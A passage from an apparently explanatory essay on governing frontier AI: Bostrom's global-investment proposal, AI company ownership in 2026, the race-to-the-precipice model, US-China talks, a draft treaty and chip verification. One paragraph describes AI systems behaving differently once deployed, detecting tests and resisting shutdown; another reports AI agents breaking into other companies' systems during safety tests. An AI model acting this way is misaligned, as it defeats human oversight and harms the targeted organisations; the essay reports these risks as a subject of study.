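A poor country with a small market and no data centres could do little except complain and sue. Only shareholders can sue, but in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, owning $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation is enough. Winning would be hard, though, because the law gives directors wide discretion in balancing profit against the company's public aim.

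Abu Dhabi has far more options. Its state-backed investment firm MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which has merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. The emirate also hosts OpenAI's first large data centre campus outside the United States, as Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence* reports.

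Bostrom also suggests shutdown keys for the American data centres, which would work like the regular signals that could keep a joint project's chips running. If nine countries held keys and any six could force a shutdown, the chips would need signals from at least four countries to keep running. Six countries could then halt the company if the United States broke its promises to foreign investors, but no single country could.

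### The fairness argument

Bostrom disputes that a government project would represent more people than a private company. The United States has 4.2% of the world's people, so a nationalised American project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. It would also exclude 74% of the world economy, or 85% after adjusting for differences in prices. If a private company's shares were on sale everywhere, many of these people could invest directly or through pension funds and state investment funds.

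He supports the argument with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It comes from the Lorenz curve, a graph of how much of the total the poorest 10%, 20% and so on hold between them. If *B* is the area under the curve, then

*G* = 1 − 2*B*

Bostrom assumes that all Americans would have equal stakes in a nationalised project and that nobody else would have any. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with base 0.042 and height 1, so *B* = 0.021 and *G* = 0.958, or about 0.96.

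No standard database measures the inequality of share ownership worldwide, so Bostrom estimates it. He starts from Credit Suisse's Gini coefficient of 0.889 for global wealth. Shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of all wealth. Bostrom therefore estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, which is slightly more equal than the nationalised project.

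Assuming equal stakes favours the nationalised project, because citizens might have little influence over it in practice. Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project even as vice-president. Bostrom adds that governments in many countries would tax shareholders' gains and spend the money on their citizens. But he acknowledges that most tax on a company's profits goes to its home country, which for AGI Corp would be the United States.

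The gap between 0.96 and 0.91 is small, and other measures of inequality reverse the result. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably an even larger proportion of company shares. In the nationalised project, any 1% of the world's population would hold at most 24% of the influence (1 ÷ 4.2). So open global investment would include more people but also give more power to the very rich.

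The fairness argument is also weaker against a joint project than against an American one. If everyone in a group of countries shares a project equally, the formula reduces to 1 minus the group's share of the world's population. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's people, which gives 0.91, in the middle of Bostrom's range for share ownership. MacAskill's plan would not give those people equal shares, but it would reserve a tenth of the equity for other countries.

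The comparison also assumes that influence is as widely spread as shares, but fund managers vote on behalf of many shareholders. The three largest (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) control about a quarter of the votes in the biggest American companies. Bostrom compares fund managers to elected representatives, but people with savings in a fund cannot vote its managers out, although they can move their money.

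### Who owns the leading companies in late 2026

When Bostrom published his paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all private companies. Since then, investors around the world have been able to buy shares in two of the three, but control remains highly concentrated.

| Company | Who can buy shares | Who controls it | Reported investors linked to foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The public, since November 2026 | Seven founders and a trust | Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Singapore |
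| OpenAI | Selected private investors | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Abu Dhabi |
| SpaceX, including xAI | The public, since mid-2026 | Elon Musk | Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia |

Anthropic raised $81 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, according to CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A company owned by its seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors. A trust with no financial stake elects the other four, and its trustees choose their own successors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Even if foreign governments bought every ordinary share, they could not elect one director against the founders' wishes.

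Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no general voting rights. They still have some leverage, because Anthropic depends on suppliers like them for computing power and financing. Zinner notes that their contracts with Anthropic give them rights that their shares do not, though there is no evidence that they have used those rights to pressure the company.

The founders' special share undermines the fairness argument. If the other 49.9% of the votes are as unequally spread as Bostrom thinks shares are, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91, the coefficient for all the votes is 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.955. By Bostrom's measure, Anthropic's shareholder votes would then be about as unequal as influence over a nationalised American project.

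Bostrom imagined giving extra votes to citizens of cooperative countries, but in practice companies have used extra votes to keep founders in charge. Musk held 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX when it filed for its IPO, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). He owned 93.6% of its class B shares, which carry ten votes each, as investingLive (2026) reported. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of Meta but casts about 61% of the votes, and all ten shareholder proposals there failed in May 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

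OpenAI is closer to another part of his design, because a charity controls it. After a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026). New investors have since put in more than $130 billion, which has probably reduced both stakes. The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, but it gave away only about $41 million that year, 0.02% of their value (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Much of this wealth is hard to turn into cash while OpenAI remains private. Still, a charity's ownership of shares does not guarantee that the money reaches the public soon.

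Foreign governments have invested heavily in AI companies. MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake on the first day of trading. Singapore's state investment fund GIC owns about 1% of Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). The Saudi company Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, and its stake is due to become SpaceX shares, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

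These investors represent few of the world's people, and some of them answer to unelected rulers. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) points out that Anthropic wants to keep AI away from repressive governments while Abu Dhabi, which he calls a repressive dictatorship, owns part of the company. Bostrom's model would make this tension permanent, since it is designed to attract investment from rival and undemocratic states.

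In practice, Chinese investors have been less welcome. Banks kept institutional investors from mainland China and Hong Kong out of Anthropic's IPO, partly because of American rules on trade in defence products, according to Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*. Banks had also excluded them from SpaceX's IPO, although they could buy its shares once trading began. The exclusion therefore denied them early access to shares, but perhaps not ownership itself. Even so, China is unlikely to treat a company as a shared undertaking when American defence trade rules help keep Chinese investors out of its IPO.

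### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Poor countries would have very little say under open global investment. Bostrom concedes this but argues that their people would probably have even less influence over an American government project or a private company that sold them no shares. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of the poor. But the price is a serious obstacle. At the IPO valuation, 1% of Anthropic would cost about $15 billion, roughly what Rwanda's economy produces in a year. Most poor countries would own almost nothing unless someone gave them shares.

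Another worry is that shareholders want profit even when the public needs caution. Bostrom expects the pursuit of profit to strongly influence the company. But AGI would affect shareholders in other ways, so he thinks they might accept lower returns for a safer world. American law also gives directors some freedom to put other aims ahead of profit, especially in a public benefit corporation. This freedom protects the public less when several companies compete, because a rival can sell whatever a careful company refuses to.

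Founder control may protect safety better than wide voting would. Anthropic's managers were able to refuse the Pentagon's demands at great cost without asking investors, and a company with thousands of ordinary voting shareholders might have given in. The arrangement is worse for investors. The Business Times reports that the finance professor Aswath Damodaran calls Anthropic's structure "deviously self-serving" and thinks its shares should be much cheaper as a result. Spreading votes more widely would make AI companies more representative, but it might also make them more focused on profit.

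Some critics object that the model would reward founders and early investors for building something that endangers everyone. Bostrom has replied online that governments should hesitate to confiscate wealth from people who followed the existing rules, but that higher taxes on enormous gains would be compatible with his model.

The model also depends on property rights surviving extreme pressure. Bostrom compares AGI companies with defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which the US government controls closely without owning. He accepts that an AGI company might be a more tempting target for seizure, because it could make huge profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work. He relies mainly on wealthy and influential shareholders to resist a seizure.

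Mexico nationalised foreign oil companies in 1938, and Iran did so in 1951, even though the companies had wealthy owners. Bostrom would reply that oil companies can reduce this risk by taking local investors as partners, and that AGI Corp would have many American shareholders. But Congress can repeal any promise it puts into law, and it would be most tempted to do so if AGI gave its owner a decisive military advantage. A government could also gain influence without seizing the company. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reported in June that Washington might become a shareholder. Buying shares at the market price would fit Bostrom's model, but demanding them for free would be a partial seizure.

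Even if foreigners kept their shares, the host government would decide what the company could sell abroad. Foreign shareholders had no right to use Anthropic's latest models during Trump's embargo in mid-2026. Bostrom expects that countries such as China might therefore continue their own AGI projects even if they invested heavily in an American company. He claims only that a share of the profits might make them race less urgently, and that they would have even more reason to race against a purely American project. Countries could add arms control or non-aggression agreements, but then much of any restraint would come from those agreements rather than from share ownership.

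Another fair criticism is that the model changes very little. Bostrom agrees that the present system already resembles it, and he partly aims to discourage governments from moving further away from it by nationalising AI. He accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. In that case, he would put government representatives inside the company or set up a board to monitor it continuously. That would give the host state more control, so foreign shareholders would need stronger guarantees.

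Bostrom also raises a doubt about his own proposal, which is that the distribution of shares might hardly matter if AGI produced almost unlimited wealth. He imagines one investor who ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1% of that wealth, enough for about ten solar systems per person. He answers that people also care about having more than others, a desire that no amount of wealth can satisfy for everyone. Governments deciding today whether to race for AGI would also find shares they already own more reassuring than the possible generosity of a future trillionaire.

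## Whether competition between nations makes AI more dangerous

Bostrom expects some countries to keep racing for AGI even if they own shares in the leading company. In 2013 he published the best-known mathematical model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. It shows how rivals can make a disaster likely even when they all want to avoid it.

### The race model

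Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each can go faster by skimping on precautions, and the winner's precautions determine how dangerous the result is.

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | The number of teams |
| *c* | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ* |
| *μ* | How much skill can matter compared with skimping on safety |
| *s* | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 to 1 |
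| *e* | Enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the winner's *s* is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does. In a disaster everyone scores 0.

Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose perfect safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected score of 0.5. But a team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to 59.5%, and its expected score to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, so the two undercut each other until both are at 0.5. Neither then has a reason to move, because going to 0.4 or 0.6 would lower its expected score from 0.25 to about 0.24. The race ends in disaster half the time, and each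 team's expected score is half what it would be if both chose perfect safety.

In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose

*s* = *μ* / (*ne*)

or perfect safety if the formula gives more than 1. The danger therefore grows with the number of teams and their enmity, and shrinks when skill matters more.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses *s* = *c* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), so the least capable teams take the most risk. When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the best two teams matters. If the gap is Δ, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or perfect safety if Δ is larger than *e*. If the leader were any more cautious, the runner-up would do better by overtaking it. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

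| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities increases the danger. Without it, teams are more careful because none knows that it is behind. But two teams with enmity of 0.5 are safer if they know both capabilities than if each knows only its own, because a team that can see it is far ahead is free to be careful.

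Adding a team can sometimes reduce the danger. If enmity is only 0.1 and each team knows its own capability, a third team lowers the danger from 39% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and a more capable team can win while taking more precautions.

These percentages follow from invented inputs and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that one team wins everything, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that precautions always slow a team down. In reality, a company can lose customers when its product misbehaves, and its rivals can copy its safety research. The model is more useful for showing which changes would reduce the danger, such as less enmity between teams or fewer teams in the race. A monopoly project of the kind MacAskill and others propose would reduce the number of teams.

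Stafford and colleagues (2022) later built a model that combined features of nuclear arms races and patent races. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that better safety techniques can increase the total risk in this model, because a state may then deploy an immature system that it would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues also found that competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, which fits the formula Δ/*e*.

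### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this kind of reasoning to the United States and China. They argue that if the United States raced to build superintelligence, it would risk being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of the AI.

At most one country can win an AI race, and the country that starts it could be overtaken. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is racing yet, so an American attempt to beat China might cause it to start.

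An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a nuclear power that was falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. A government might also attack first if it saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

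Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt the last of these routes, preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over activity that looks harmless. The political scientist James Fearon also thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. The risk therefore seems low for now, but it could rise quickly if one country's AI visibly began to improve itself.

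Losing control of AI is the risk with no precedent in earlier arms races. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that obeys during training may act differently afterwards, and frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, so a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. It could harm people without being hostile to them, and Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

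Racing makes AI more dangerous because it takes time, money and people away from safety research. Rivals also keep more secrets from each other and have more reason to loosen restraints. Even if most developers are careful, the least careful one may determine the outcome, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that officials would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, and they compare this pressure to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the race model, such officials have an enmity close to 1, meaning they consider a rival's victory almost as bad as an AI disaster.

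It is harder to establish how much competition has already weakened precautions. Rendall and colleagues point out that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. This is direct evidence that rivalry affects policy, but it does not show that a particular model is less safe than it would have been without a rival, and nobody can observe what would have happened without one.

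### Whether a long lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He wanted a US government project to gain a lead long enough to leave time for safety, and he thought the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

The race model partly supports him. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, while one with a lead of 0.6 chooses 0.6. But safety depends on the lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), so halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. A country that widens its lead through hostile measures gains no safety if those measures raise enmity in the same proportion. American restrictions on selling chips to China may both widen the American lead and raise enmity.

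Rendall and colleagues question the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's plan. For it to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, then either accept American terms or be defeated without unbearable harm to Americans. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in Washington. Most importantly, a lead allows a government to be cautious, but the government must also want to be. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to be cautious.

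A lead in AI can also be smaller than it looks. Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that key ideas about AI would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory. Rivals would then stay close behind, and a plan that left safety work until just before the breakthrough would have almost no time for it.

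Supporters of racing also warn that a country that slows down alone will lose its lead to a less careful one. In the model, this is true of large sacrifices, because a leader that raises its safety level above Δ/*e* gives its rival a reason to overtake it. Below that level, extra precautions do not put the leader at a disadvantage. The warning is therefore a weak reason to skip small precautions, such as testing an AI system for a few weeks before release. It is a stronger argument against a unilateral halt lasting years, which would use up any lead the United States now has.

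### Whether China is racing

The case for an American sprint to superintelligence is much weaker if China is not trying to get there first. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese officials do not talk in public as if they were racing. The paper quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when the government fears a foreign competitor.

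American policy has been inconsistent too. Washington has let Nvidia sell its second-tier H200 chips to China under licence, which would be odd if the two countries were in a decisive race. A rule further limiting Chinese access to advanced chips then took effect on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought that industry was probably many years behind.

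There is better evidence of competition in military AI. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. But an army can want faster decisions without its government trying to build superintelligence. China's position just behind the leaders is also ambiguous, because a country that is trying and failing to lead looks much like one that is content to follow at lower cost.

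Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, so nobody outside the Chinese leadership can rule out a hidden programme. Judging by the visible evidence, Rendall and colleagues are probably right that China is not sprinting. But both countries will race if each believes the other is racing, and American officials now say openly that their country is in a race.

### The Baruch Plan and the nuclear analogy

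The United States tried to prevent a nuclear arms race by agreement while it was the only country with the bomb. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. It would punish violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

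The order of these steps was a serious problem for the Soviet Union, which would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had the bomb. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse, a ban that would require states to destroy their bombs within three months, with controls to come later and the veto kept. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

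Historians disagree about which obstacle mattered most. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) list the growing hostility of the early Cold War, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that preserves one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other.

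If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, an AI agreement has better prospects when the two countries are nearly even than when one is far ahead. That is the most dangerous time in the race model, and also when both countries have the most to gain from stopping. Zaidi and Dafoe offer some encouragement. They find that between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the atomic bomb made proposals respectable that would normally seem naive. An AI disaster, or a narrow escape from one, might create a similar opportunity.

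The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has limits. Unlike a bomb, AI has uses across the economy. Private companies develop it, software is easier to hide than a uranium plant, and experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. After reviewing 43 studies that draw on nuclear history, Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

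### What inspectors could check

Governments fear that rivals will cheat, so an agreement to stop racing would need inspections. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, and the largest data centres are too big to hide. Inspectors could compare chip manufacturers' sales records with the serial numbers of the chips in each data centre.

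However, counting chips does not reveal whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it is working on, and that developers keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would then check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched the declared runs. Another proposal is to slow the connections between groups of chips, which would hinder training large models but still let the chips serve users.

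Smuggled chips would escape these checks unless inspectors could trace every sale. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Limits on compute would therefore delay the problem, perhaps for a long time, but not solve it permanently.

Inspection also exposes secrets, because an inspector who can read a chip's memory may be able to steal the model. American and Chinese officials would be equally alarmed to have the other country's inspectors in their data centres. Hatz reports that Jeffrey Ding studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that the more complex a technology is, the more trust its owners need before they share information about it.

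The race model finds that it can be dangerous for teams to know about each other's capabilities. This is not an argument against inspecting whether teams keep to an agreed limit, because such inspections check how careful they are. In the example with two teams, an inspector who could enforce perfect safety would double both teams' expected scores. But inspectors would probably learn about capabilities as well, so a good system would tell each government little more than whether its rival was complying.

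### A draft agreement to stop

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned these ideas into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities until development could continue safely. People could keep using existing AI.

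The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4 and a thousandth of the threshold in MacAskill's joint project. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal but monitored. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a registered facility where inspectors could check its use.

The limit is 16 chips because a cluster that small could break the rule only very slowly. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would get there in less than three hours, so inspectors would have to watch large data centres continuously.

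The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, since inspectors cannot monitor ideas the way they can count chips. Scientists would also dislike it, although governments have long classified research on nuclear weapons.

Under the proposed agreement, countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips, and members could even sabotage or attack a dangerous project. The threat might work against a small state, but threatening a nuclear power would bring back the danger of war the agreement was meant to reduce. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will does not exist.

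Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that threats could restrain the great powers without a treaty. Under what they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each country refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. This threat is less certain than nuclear retaliation because nobody knows whether cyberattacks could stop a well-protected project. A government might go ahead if it doubted that its rivals could sabotage its project, or it might attack a rival it wrongly suspected of running a secret one.

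### The calls to slow down and the talks with China

By September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies were asking for slower development of the most powerful models because of the growing risks, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reported that their AI agents broke into other companies' systems during safety tests. The executives' position fits the race model, in which each team would prefer that everyone slow down but loses by slowing down alone. A general slowdown would also suit the companies already in the lead.

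President Trump played down the calls, saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a statement that Rendall and colleagues quote. But his government was already talking to China about the risks. In May, he and President Xi Jinping had agreed in Beijing to launch an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said at the time that the two governments wanted to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

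Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in New York on 20 September, as part of their trade negotiations. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The two sides did not discuss American controls on chip exports, according to Reuters, as cited in Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). Leaving chips out makes the talks easier to hold, but chips are the main thing that an agreement to slow AI development would have to count.

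Trump and Xi endorsed the idea in Washington later that week. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold another round of the dialogue in November. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid on their own, Washington would need a quick and credible way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted there, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but considers an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely".

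The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. At one point he applied this to "any military decisions" and at another only to "major" operations, a difference that would determine whether a drone could choose its own targets. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because inspectors can count chips but cannot see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation before approving it.

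On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred term, super intelligence. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, concluded that Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage.

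Some analysts think the talks mainly serve Beijing. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, as saying that China's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". But the same talks could both delay American chip restrictions and reduce the danger of AI, and the United States tightened its restrictions anyway.

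The officials' next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but in early December it was still unclear whether it had taken place or produced anything. Bessent had said in November, ahead of the Shenzhen summit, that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) argues that they should also discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be a modest form of joint restraint, and much easier to negotiate than a limit on training, since neither country would have to give up its place in the race. Trump and Xi will have another chance to discuss it in December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

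## Whether a shared responsibility can be divided among nations

Any agreement on joint guardrails for AI has to settle what each country must do, but philosophers disagree about whether a shared responsibility can be divided among countries.

### Assigning duties to particular states

The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, argued that a shared responsibility can be divided among nations. He starts from the premise that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, such as a duty to save people from drowning. If hundreds of bathers swam out to one drowning person, they would get in each other's way and several might drown. Appointing a lifeguard avoids this by making everyone's general duty the lifeguard's special duty.

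Goodin thinks a government's duties to its own citizens work the same way. Each state looks after its own people because everyone is better off with one protector each, just as hospital patients do better with their own doctor than with a little of every doctor's time. Dividing the work helps because specialists do some of it better and nobody can keep track of every case. Indonesia's government, for example, probably knows more than any other about how fraudsters use AI in Indonesian, and it can prosecute them.

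But a state needs enough resources for the people in its care, and if it lacks them, other states should help it. If someone has no protector, or one that fails, all states become jointly responsible for that person, as all of a hospital's doctors are responsible for a patient who is missing from every doctor's list. Goodin also thinks states may press the interests of their own citizens hard only if everyone else has a competent protector too.

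The last condition is a problem for supporters of national control over AI. The government of a poor country cannot test a frontier model or make a Californian company change one, so by Goodin's standard its citizens have no competent protector against the dangers of that model. The American government would then be wrong to consider only the safety of Americans. Goodin concluded that, in the world as it is, putting compatriots first is often wrong.

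### A responsibility that nobody can parcel out

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), the political theorist Iris Marion Young thought that some responsibilities cannot be handed out like this. Her main example is the clothing industry. An earlier version of the essay (2005) describes the American retailer J.C. Penney, which had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. An order could pass through an importer, an exporter and several contractors before it reached a woman sewing at home. A court can punish a factory owner who breaks labour law, but the owner may be under pressure from competitors who pay just as little, and the retailers and shoppers who keep the system going break no law.

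Under Young's "social connection model", everyone who takes part in such a process shares responsibility for changing it. Nobody can work out which part of the harm is theirs. They can meet the responsibility only by acting together, so a shopper who stops buying the shirts has not completed a share of it. Young thought some people bear more responsibility than others, and suggested that people consider how much power they have over the process, how much they gain from it, how strong their interest in changing it is, and whether they belong to a group that could act.

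Frontier AI fits this description well. It depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, American data centres, Gulf investors and more than a billion users. If competition leads companies to release unsafe models, all of these people are involved in the result, though few intended it.

However, a responsibility that isn't divided into shares is hard to act on. Liam Murphy, a philosopher of law, uses climate treaties to show the problem in *International Responsibility for Global Environmental Harm*. The Kyoto Protocol gave developed countries specific targets, so anyone could check whether Japan had met its own. The parties to the Paris Agreement took on a shared goal without dividing it among themselves. Murphy thinks such a shared duty can require, at most, that governments meet again to work out the details. Young's model describes better than Goodin's how dangers like those of AI arise,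 but a government could accept all of it and still not know how much to spend or which law to pass.

### Why a tenth of the work is not a tenth of the result

When ten states divide a task, each may be tempted to think it produces a tenth of the benefit. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) called this the share-of-the-total view and argued that it is a mistake.

Suppose rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform would raise the lift and save them. Four rescuers are already on their way. A fifth could join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If the fifth joins, each rescuer's share of the lives saved is 20, which looks better than ten. But the four would have saved the miners anyway, so joining them means that ten people die needlessly.

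In another version there are only four possible rescuers, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere instead. On the share-of-the-total view, this rescuer's share of the miners is only 25 lives, so the rescuer should leave. The hundred miners would then die. Parfit concludes that people should compare what would happen if they acted with what would happen if they didn't. By that test, each of the four saves all hundred miners, with the others' help.

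The same test applies to countries. Suppose an agreement to track every advanced AI chip would work only if the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands all took part. If the Dutch government credited itself with only a third of the benefit, it might decide to spend the money on something else, and the agreement would collapse. Each of the three countries should instead count the whole benefit. Their figures add up to 300%, but this isn't a problem, because each figure measures what would be lost without that country. The first version of the rescue applies to countries too. If five governments already pay for enough safety testing in English, a sixth would do more good by paying for tests in Swahili.

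Parfit also answers a common excuse for building dangerous technology, that someone else would do it anyway. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot changed whether he died. Parfit says both still acted wrongly, because together they killed him. Two governments that each let a company publish a model useful for making biological weapons would be in the same position.

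In one of Parfit's cases, however, the excuse works. One person has given a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. A second person can save somebody else's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man painlessly. Parfit thinks the second person would be right to do this, since the man was about to die anyway. Some people argue similarly that a democracy should build superintelligence before a dictatorship does. But their argument works only if the rival would go ahead whatever the democracy did. If an American sprint would cause China to race, as Rendall and colleagues fear, the comparison fails.

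### When two states out of ten default

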